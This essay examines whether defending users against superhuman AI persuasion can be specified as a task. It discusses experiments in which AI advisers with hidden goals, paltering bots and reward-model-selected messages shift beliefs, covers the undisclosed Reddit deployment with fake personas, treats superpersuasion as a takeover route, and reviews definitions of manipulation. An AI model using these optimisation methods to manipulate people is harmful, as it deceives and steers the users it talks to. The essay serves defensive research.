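# Defending human beliefs against superhuman AI persuasion: can the task be specified?

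## What the user asks for and why it is hard to specify

Defending human beliefs against AI persuasion is a problem in AI safety. A user tells an AI assistant, called the defending assistant, "protect me from manipulation" while other AI systems, working for other people, try to change what the user believes and wants. The attackers are AI systems, or people using them, that choose messages for their effect on the user and not for the user's benefit. An attacker may work for a fund manager, a political campaign or a religious movement, and it need not lie or wish the user any harm. It may also be more persuasive than the best humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a series of four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters.

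A user who asks an assistant to defend their beliefs against superhuman AI persuasion presumably still wants to hear that a medicine has side effects, that a candidate took bribes, or that an argument they have relied on for years is flawed. Any of these messages might change the user's mind, and the user would be glad of it. So the assistant can't simply block persuasive messages the way a filter blocks spam. It has to prevent some changes of mind and allow others, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

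Here, persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, and philosophers and lawmakers dispute where it begins. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts one distinction from earlier work, in which rational persuasion appeals to reason and sound arguments, while manipulation misrepresents facts and appeals to cognitive biases. This distinction is good enough for a lie about a fund's fees, but it helps less with a sound argument that the sender picked from a thousand sound ones because this reader could not resist it.

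A specification states a task precisely enough to tell success from failure. "Protect me from manipulation" is not yet a specification, unlike "delete every message from this address." When nobody can measure a goal directly, designers usually use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. They might count the messages the assistant flags, but that number also rises with every false alarm, meaning a warning about an honest and useful message. They might ask users how satisfied they are, but a thoroughly manipulated user may be very satisfied. Or they might track how little the user's opinions change over a year, but the assistant can get a perfect score by blocking every message.

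The last term is intent alignment, the property of an AI system that it is trying to do what its user wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it this way on the podcast AXRP (2021). His essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* adds that an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its user wants them is aligned even if the user wanted something else. Christiano says an aligned system can also make moral and psychological errors. He leaves most of the work of fixing them outside his definition because he considers it less urgent and thinks it probably needs quite different techniques. A defending assistant could therefore be intent aligned, and try as hard as it can to keep manipulation out, without knowing which messages to stop.

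### Dai's two problems

In December 2018 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, described this predicament in a short post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". The post starts from an analogy with machine-learning systems, which go wrong on adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool them) and under distributional shift (when inputs are unlike those they learned from). Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses.

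If they are not, an AI system that means well can corrupt its user by accident, which is the first of Dai's two problems. Such a system could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up with, or put them in situations so new that their values no longer apply or give essentially random answers. It could offer pleasures that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of video games and social media. Even finding out what a person most wants is risky, because trying many options and keeping whichever the person likes best is much the same search that would find the person's weak spots. A user who asks for help with a moral question may get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai grants that some of this would happen without AI, but he expects AI to make it much worse by speeding up new technology more than the understanding of how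 to handle it.

The defending assistant faces this problem directly, because every warning it writes is itself a message from a capable AI system about what to believe. In the discussion under the post, Dai described the dilemma of an AI system that faces choices it cannot settle alone and cannot ask its user about without the risk of corrupting them. A very cautious system may freeze or make many poor decisions that only look safe, while a less cautious one may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

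Dai's other problem is deliberate attack. He expected a world with many AI systems, some unaligned and some aligned to other owners, and in such a world people have a strong incentive to use their own AI to shift other people's values in a direction that benefits themselves, even where the victims lose more than the attacker gains. The attacker also has the easier job. It can check whether the target has accepted the intended values, or has started to act in ways that profit the attacker, and it can keep the messages that worked and drop the others. That is an ordinary optimization problem, of the sort AI systems are good at. (Dai adds that people with simple values have an advantage in such a contest.)

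The defender has nothing comparable to check. If the user reads a message and changes their mind, they may have been manipulated, or they may have learned something. If they do not change their mind, the assistant may have protected them, or it may have helped to keep them ignorant. The assistant cannot judge from either outcome how well it did unless it can already distinguish manipulation from useful information, and Dai argues that nobody knows how to build that ability into it.

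One defence that avoids the distinction is to cut off all outside contact. Dai notes that this would have to include contact with other humans, because any of them might be passing on the words of someone else's AI. He rejects it because people develop morally by talking to each other, and an isolated user would stop developing. People who think their present values may be mistaken would lose the most. Someone with no such doubts could tell an AI to block everything that might change their mind and, by their own standards, lose nothing.

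One reader of the post doubted the analogy with machine learning, since people can reason explicitly and should often notice when something is off. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and thought this may be enough against other humans much of the time. But both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He did not expect the safeguard to hold against much stronger optimization. This is a guess about systems that did not exist in 2018, but a fairly reasonable one.

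Another reader asked how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard the person judges by. Dai had no formal answer, but he offered the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that a person learned as a child, or can give deep reasons for, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. The question is awkward for the defending assistant, because calling a change of values "corruption" requires a standard other than the user's values before or after the change. An obvious candidate is what the user would want after idealized deliberation, meaning thought with enough time, enough information and no outside pressure, but nobody can observe that.

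### Why the difficulties are worse together

The deliberate attack combines three difficulties. People have no agreed definition of manipulation, they have no reliable way to check whether a particular message manipulated someone, and an opponent is working against the defence. Engineers fairly often cope with each of these on its own.

People can train a model to recognize something they can't define, as long as they can recognize it themselves. Nobody has written a satisfactory rule for telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but image classifiers learned the difference from photographs that people had labelled. If users could look back at a conversation and reliably say whether it had manipulated them, an assistant could learn from their answers even without an agreed definition of manipulation.

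Lacking a cheap test is tolerable when the definition is clear and nobody exploits the gap. Doctors may agree on what a disease is but have no cheap test for it, so they diagnose most patients by symptoms and save the expensive examination for a few. They get some cases wrong, but tumours do not change in response to what the symptom checklist misses, so the error rate stays roughly constant and doctors can plan around it.

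Opposition is manageable when both sides can see the result. Chess programs improve by playing strong opponents because the rules determine who won. An assistant could train against increasingly strong attackers in the same way if it learned after every conversation whether the attacker had succeeded.

The user who asks for protection from manipulation faces all three difficulties at once, and each rules out the usual remedy for the others. People who disagree about what counts as manipulation cannot label the disputed cases, which are the ones that matter. Without a check, the assistant's mistakes go unnoticed. An attacker that tests its messages will drift toward whatever the assistant lets through, whether or not anyone understands why it gets through.

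### Three cases

How much of this bites depends on the attack, so it helps to have some particular attacks in mind.

In case A, the user is choosing an investment and takes advice from a financial adviser bot with a hidden goal of steering the user to a fund that earns its owner more. Wachowiak and colleagues tested nearly this situation as one of four scenarios in a study with 120 people. Participants wanted to maximize their returns and, after talking to an AI broker, chose among three simulated funds with different payoff probabilities and fees. The adversarial version of the broker steered them toward a worse fund with a high fee. Because the choice had a right answer, the experimenters could measure how often the attacker won and how much a defence helped. A second AI system that watched the conversation and sent the participant private warnings cut the broker's success rate by 45 percentage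 points. A defender therefore seems able to make real progress when the only problem is that the adviser works against the user. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) suggests that such an adviser does not need much skill, since AI agents with only a hidden objective swayed people's decisions nearly as much as agents that also used established psychological strategies.

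Even in case A, the right answer depends on what the user wants. When the broker was honest, the warning system sometimes treated the broker's interest in the best expected return as a sign of manipulation, and it reinforced some participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome. Its warnings might have been decent advice for someone who dislikes risk, but they counted as mistakes because the experimenters had fixed the goal in advance, which real users seldom do for their assistants.

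In case B, a campaign bot writes to the user before a local vote on a housing tax. Every sentence it sends is true, but each was chosen to push the user toward the same side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested something similar with conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. When OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory and was allowed to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the experimenters told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by about 4.6 points, although an automated fact-checker rated only 5.9 percent of its claims as false. Part of this reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. Where it did argue, it kept 64 percent of the original effect. Costello and colleagues call the use of true statements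 to mislead "paltering", and they distinguish the truth of each claim (local truth) from the truth of the conclusion it supports (global truth).

An assistant that checks facts would pass nearly everything the campaign bot sends. The experimenters could establish that 91 percent of the theories were false, so they knew which way an honest conversation ought to lead. The assistant has no established right answer for a housing tax. Human advocates also routinely leave out the other side's best facts, and many people would not call that manipulation. The main problem in Case B is checking for manipulation, closely followed by the lack of a definition of it.

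In case C, the user has been writing about ethics for some months to a thoughtful correspondent. The correspondent is an AI system that drafts many replies to each letter and sends the one most likely to persuade the user. Everything it writes may be true, and some of its arguments may be excellent.

Experiments already show that chatbots can move people's moral views in a direction their designers choose. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One reasoned from deontology, the view that morality means following universal rules, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that it means maximizing overall well-being. Each group moved toward its chatbot's theory. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by about half a standard deviation in deontological inclination and about three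 quarters of a standard deviation in utilitarian inclination.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a chatbot to shift moral judgments in both directions within a single experiment. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it argued for leniency, and both changes persisted at a follow-up two weeks later. Extreme ratings might have drifted toward the middle without the chatbot, but Teng and colleagues report control analyses that rule out this explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one about equally likable and convincing, which suggests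 that they did not notice the attempt to persuade them. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently, so it would be too strong to say that the chatbot converted anyone.

Both teams could measure how far people's views moved and in which direction, which is all an attacker needs to know. The defending assistant in case C would have to know whether the user's moral views had improved, and neither team could measure that kind of change. Moral philosophers have not settled the dispute between deontology and utilitarianism, so there is no agreed standard for judging the user's views. The user's own approval is not a reliable substitute, because it is among the things the correspondent is trying to change.

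### Whether solving the specified problems is enough

Much AI safety work consists of turning a worry into a task that people can state and test, then solving that task. Suppose AI systems eventually solve every problem their operators can specify. Would that prevent catastrophe, or is "protect me from manipulation" a problem that could matter for human survival and that nobody knows how to specify?

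*AI Neorealism*, an essay by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), lists "superpersuasion" among the routes to an unrecoverable catastrophe, in which an AI system produces stimuli that reliably make humans adopt its arbitrary goals. The essay also considers it at most a useful subproblem to build an AI that optimizes for whatever its operators specified.

Dalrymple is nonetheless hopeful about one set of specified problems. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", as *Safety First* explains it, is that avoiding terrible outcomes may be separable from getting everything people want, and easier. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* gives a version in which keeping certain features of the world all near zero makes existential safety highly probable. Many of these features would concern boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. *Getting traction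 on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* illustrates the idea with violence and pandemics, which cross such boundaries, and cancer, which arises inside them and so isn't covered. The same page raises the objection that no finite list of rules would ensure safety. Even if that objection fails, persuasion is a hard case for the hypothesis, because a letter that changes someone's mind either crosses no boundary of this kind or crosses one in the way that every letter does.

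Dai is less hopeful. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, from November 2025, he argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow an AI system into use while problems they understand look unsolved, but may well allow it while obscure ones remain. Solving only the problems they understand could then lead them to deploy the system sooner, with the obscure problems still unsolved. Some readers replied that leaders deploy systems despite even the obvious problems. If they are right, Dai's argument is much weaker. That same month, seven years after the original post, Dai still listed intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*.

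Manipulation is not clearly an obscure problem, though, because the worry is easy to explain to a minister. It is harder to give the minister a test that an assistant could pass or fail. The likelier mistake is to treat success on a proxy as success on the whole problem. An assistant that catches hidden fees and false claims would do well in case A, and an official who saw the results could reasonably conclude that users were safe, even though the correspondent in case C was still writing letters.

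## How AI persuaders are optimized and how strong they are

The attacker's task, unlike the defending assistant's, fits on one line. Let X be what the attacker wants the user to do, such as buying the high-fee fund or voting against the housing tax. Let h be everything the attacker knows about the user, including their conversation so far. Each time it writes, the attacker follows one rule:

Choose the message m that maximizes P(X | m, h)

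Here P(X | m, h) is the probability that a user with history h does X after reading m. An attacker that wants to change a belief rather than cause an action can maximize the expected change in the user's answer to a survey question. Neither objective has a term for whether m is true or whether X is good for the user. An attacker can constrain its search to true messages, as the campaign bot in case B does.

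The attacker has to estimate this probability from how people have reacted to earlier messages, and most of the engineering goes into that estimate.

### How the optimization works

The simplest method is to write many messages, predict the effect of each and send the best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o argued with people about political issues, and measured how far each person's opinion moved. They then used these records to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts from the conversation so far how much a candidate reply will change the person's mind. At every turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. The correspondent in case C chooses letters in much the same way.

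On a 100-point scale of agreement, this selection increased the effect of two freely downloadable Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller one became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available. An attacker therefore doesn't need a leading company's model or a way around its safeguards. For models that were already strong, selection added only about 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less variety to select from.

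A simple statistical model supports that guess. Suppose the true effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's predictions correlate with the true effects at ρ. Sending the highest-rated of k drafts gains about ρ × σ × e(k) over sending a random one, where e(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. e(k) is about 1.6 for 12 drafts and 3.2 for 1,000, so an attacker who writes about eighty times as many drafts only doubles the gain. The gain also rises in direct proportion to how much the drafts' effects vary and how well the predictions correlate with them. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately limited the variety by having all the drafts at a given turn follow the same persuasion strategy, so they consider their result a lower bound.

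Training the Llama models to copy persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment worked less well than selection. It added 0.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A conversation also gives the attacker feedback that a leaflet can't. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. Each answer from the user shows which objections remain, and the reward model took those answers into account. Over several months, an attacker could judge its letters by what the user eventually does. It might then prefer a letter that changes nothing this week but makes the user trust the next ten. The experiments measured conversations that lasted minutes, so we can learn little from them about this kind of attack.

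Records that pair conversations with their effects are the scarce input for training AI persuaders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, does not share most of the transcripts from its latest persuasion study, partly because others could train persuasion models on them. A company that sells products through a chatbot would collect similar records as part of its normal business.

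### What makes a persuader stronger

Selection was one of several methods that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers treat as equal in size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than they estimate a hundredfold increase in computation would add.

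Personalization, which is behind much of the worry about political targeting, added less than half a point. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Models given it shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than facts. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

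Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent of claims as accurate when the model was told to argue from facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, even though nobody had told them to make false claims.

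The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. A defending assistant that relies on checking facts could therefore remove every false claim and still leave some of the persuasion in place. When Costello and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell sharply but did not disappear.

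Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an attacker combining the best model, instructions, personalization and training they had tested could achieve an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the attacker's claims would be inaccurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion on upcoming votes. Their chatbots argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Another experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations ran for three to five rounds, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that about six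 minutes of conversation had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad.

Participants in that study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results are harder to apply to a real campaign, where voters may not know. It also means that knowing about the attempt was not enough to protect people from it.

### Contests with expert humans

An AI can be more persuasive than a television ad but less persuasive than a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a paper by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions, compares AI systems directly with expert humans. The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting data. In the three experiments on opinions, people chatted by text about a British policy question for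 a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
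| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the policy questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 laypeople and debaters, and even the most persuasive person was four points below the AI average.

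They then tried to help the humans catch up. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. (The 6.0 compares the two sides within the first experiment only, so it differs from the pooled figure in the table.)

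The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' speed and message length. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of less than two points either way. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. So the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver, rather than from special insight into its listener.

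*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, a Techdirt article, quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who considers this good news for human reasonableness because people respond to facts. He may be partly right, but accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so people were responding to whatever looked like a fact. The researchers also can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

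The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

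In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among participants in the opinion experiments who responded, the effect of a single conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment.

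### Whether the effects carry over to the world

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the influence of AI persuaders in politics and on social media and found almost none. We would expect to see some if anyone can rent a persuader that beats champion debaters. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending, but they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 percent of those it targeted responded. Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none had attracted much of a real audience. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

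Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an AI-generated ad is a fixed message, while the laboratory results are mostly about conversations. A polling error of about four points is also weak evidence of whether the ads worked, because a national election depends on so much besides advertising. The response rate is much better evidence, and a second source supports the same conclusion. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from CBS News, reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 per thousand messages. If every conversation had the full laboratory effect of 12.9 points, the average shift per message sent would be about 0.15 points, most of which would fade within a year. People who answer campaign texts differ from paid participants, so the real figure could be higher or lower, but it would have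 to be many times higher to match the laboratory effect.

Tadepalli's explanation is that the experiments make persuasion easy. Participants have agreed to a long conversation, they read all of it, and they may not hold their views very strongly. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but modest. The researchers who ran the expert contests concede much of this, and note that 14 minutes of sustained conversation by text is difficult to reproduce outside a paid survey.

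Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, rates current AI's persuasive ability between that of the median human and the median professional. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch is rating a much broader ability, which includes building relationships, persuading whole populations and changing what everyone takes for granted, as well as winning a single conversation. Linch also doubts that giving away part of a pound predicts larger donations, and trusts a general impression of AI's real-world effects more than the limited experimental evidence.

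The same article describes evidence that laboratory tests may underestimate how persuasive an unscrupulous attacker could be. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors had rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran the model on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and it did about as well as the 98th percentile of users. Its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. An ethics board would normally forbid this deception, but a real attacker would be willing to use it. The two percentiles come from different measures, so the gap between them is only suggestive. People who post on that forum have also already agreed to give arguments their attention, so the result doesn't answer Tadepalli's main point.

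A better reply to Tadepalli is that people increasingly start the conversation themselves, so a persuader doesn't have to win their attention. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (NPR, 2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views, but an attacker who controlled such an assistant, or the sources it draws on, would get the kind of long, willing conversation that the experiments had to pay participants to have.

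Campaigns already try to influence those sources. Marketplace reports that consultants tell candidates to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and other sites that chatbots learn from. Much of this is harmless so far. For example, one candidate for a transit board near Denver created profiles for himself and his opponents on an election website because chatbots had no information about the race.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the reply to future systems. Such an AI could influence a person's close allies and basically all the information the person sees, and avoiding it might be impossible. These systems don't exist yet, so an empty inbox in 2026 is not evidence for or against the argument. The argument does suggest that the attention barrier depends on how much of a person's information passes through AI systems, which can change even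 if the models get no more persuasive.

The barrier also protects the user much more in case B than in cases A and C. The campaign bot in case B writes uninvited, and most people will ignore it. In case A the user asked the adviser for help, and in case C the user looks forward to the letters, so low response rates to campaign texts give little reason to expect the barrier to protect the user in either case.

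### What "superhuman" has meant so far

Current AI systems are superhuman persuaders in the sense that, in a text conversation with a stranger who has agreed to talk, they change opinions more than expert humans do on average and raise more money in small donations. That advantage held for all ten policy questions in the expert contests and for nearly every group of participants.

Nobody has shown that AI persuaders can convince every person of any position. Among people who opposed the assigned position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. That is a large difference, but about half of the opponents still did not support the position after talking to the AI. The human experts were also strangers to their audience. A friend, a family doctor, an experienced negotiator or a canvasser talking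 to people at their door might do better. There may also be psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, in which case better optimization would bring diminishing gains.

On the other hand, the AI systems in the expert contests were general-purpose models with good instructions. The researchers had not trained them on measured opinion change, and the models had one short conversation on each topic with a person they knew almost nothing about. The correspondent in case C has months of letters and can learn from every answer. The researchers leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. The effects may add up, or each may fade like the first.

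## Attempts to define manipulation

The defending assistant has to decide whether a message is manipulative, which a persuader that maximizes P(X | m, h) never has to do. Philosophy is the obvious place to look for help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts with Irving, who wants Tonya to do X instead of Y. He has failed to convince her with reasons and won't use force. The entry lists ten tactics he could still try, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, sulking and making her doubt her own judgment. Most people would call most of these manipulation, but it is much harder to explain what they have in common and what separates them from honest persuasion and from coercion.

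Manipulation can be defined as wrongful influence or "unfair persuasion". These definitions name the subject, but the assistant can't use them as instructions unless it already knows which influence is wrongful or unfair. Most philosophers avoid such definitions. Allen Wood, for example, argues that moral criticism should identify facts about a situation that give us reason to condemn it. The assistant needs such facts in practice because it can act only on what it can find out about a message, its sender or its reader.

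### Definitions by method

Perhaps the most natural definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason. Read strictly, this covers subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning, at least as people commonly (and probably wrongly) imagine them, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still thinks about whether to put up with the guilt or the sulking. Read loosely, it covers any non-rational influence, which is far too much. Smokers often learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and dressing up for an interview is poor evidence of what a candidate is like on other days, but few people would call either manipulation. We could count suitable emotional appeals as rational, but then someone has to say which appeals are suitable, which is almost the original question.

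The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation that Wachowiak and colleagues adopt belongs to this family. It comes from El-Sayed and co-authors, who count misrepresenting facts, appealing to biases and appealing to heuristics, or mental shortcuts, as manipulation. To apply this definition, the assistant must know the facts and which shortcuts a message relies on. It can probably apply the definition in case A if the adviser misstates a fund's returns. But the definition also counts "when in doubt, pick the fund with the lowest fee" as manipulation because it appeals to a shortcut, even though it is decent advice.

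Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a narrower and very influential account, in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This account fits misdirection and gaslighting well. It also fits a surgeon who tells a patient that 90 percent of patients survive, rather than that 10 percent die, to avoid putting the patient off. The standard objection is that people can also manipulate others openly, through nagging, peer pressure or guilt trips. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding their intentions either.

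AI researchers often build on this account anyway. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire. Case B suggests how this could happen, because the campaign bot could begin with "I am an AI working for the No campaign, and I choose what I tell you for its effect on your vote" and then send exactly the same facts as before. It would no longer hide its influence or its aim, but the facts may well still persuade voters, since those in Lin and colleagues' election experiments changed their views even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

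Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. This addition helps with case B, where the facts are true but one-sided.

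However, philosophers disagree about whose standard of "faulty" applies. Some say a manipulator tries to induce a state of mind that the manipulator regards as faulty. This definition may not cover an AI persuader, which might have no view about the housing tax. Others say the state of mind must actually be faulty. On this view, the assistant has to know the truth about the tax, and a neighbour who passes on an honest mistake could count as a manipulator.

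Trickery also doesn't explain nagging or emotional blackmail, so a third group describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug takes it anyway, because his doctor would be upset if he refused. An assistant could often spot this in a transcript, since pressure only works if the target notices it. But most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, and the attackers in our three cases don't need it. (The correspondent in case C could threaten to stop writing, but that would be rather clumsy for a system with so many drafts to choose from.)

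Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more of Irving's tactics, but it doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. In 2025, Noggle proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, while pressure induces an akratic choice, one that people make against their own better judgment. An assistant that used this definition would have to recognize mistakes. In case A, choosing the high-fee fund is a mistake given what the user wants, but in case C, someone would have to decide whether giving up deontology is a mistake.

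Michael Klenk argues that what makes a sender manipulative is influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. This account fits AI persuaders well, because a system that maximizes P(X | m, h) disregards reasons by construction, and it covers all three cases. But it also covers a health service's chatbot if its designers tuned it only to maximize the number of smokers who quit. It even covers an excellent argument if the system would have sent a bad one that worked better. The user would presumably want to read that excellent argument. The assistant also can't tell from a letter how the sender chose it.

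### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four things that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It examines how to measure each but doesn't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to their effects and from there to the reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the user's mind, the system has an incentive to change the user's mind. For the persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues built, the path runs from message to opinion to reward. But a tutoring program that picks maths exercises to improve learning has the same kind of path and would be useless without one. So an incentive is not enough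 for manipulation. Nor is it strictly necessary, because a system could manipulate someone by chance.

Requiring intent would exclude such accidents. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending something if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, whether or not it has a mind. One test is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. A developer could run this test on its own system, but the defending assistant sees only the letters. It might vary the user's replies and watch how the correspondent adapts, though a sincere friend would adapt too.

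Covertness is also hard to measure. A user may not know that an AI system is involved, how it picks its messages, or how its makers trained it, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance should make the influence covert. If researchers ask people what they noticed, some will be wrong, and the question itself may prompt people to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. This seems too simple, because the definition of coercion they cite requires that the coercer leave the target only one acceptable option, and a voter who receives an unwelcome campaign text can still vote either way.

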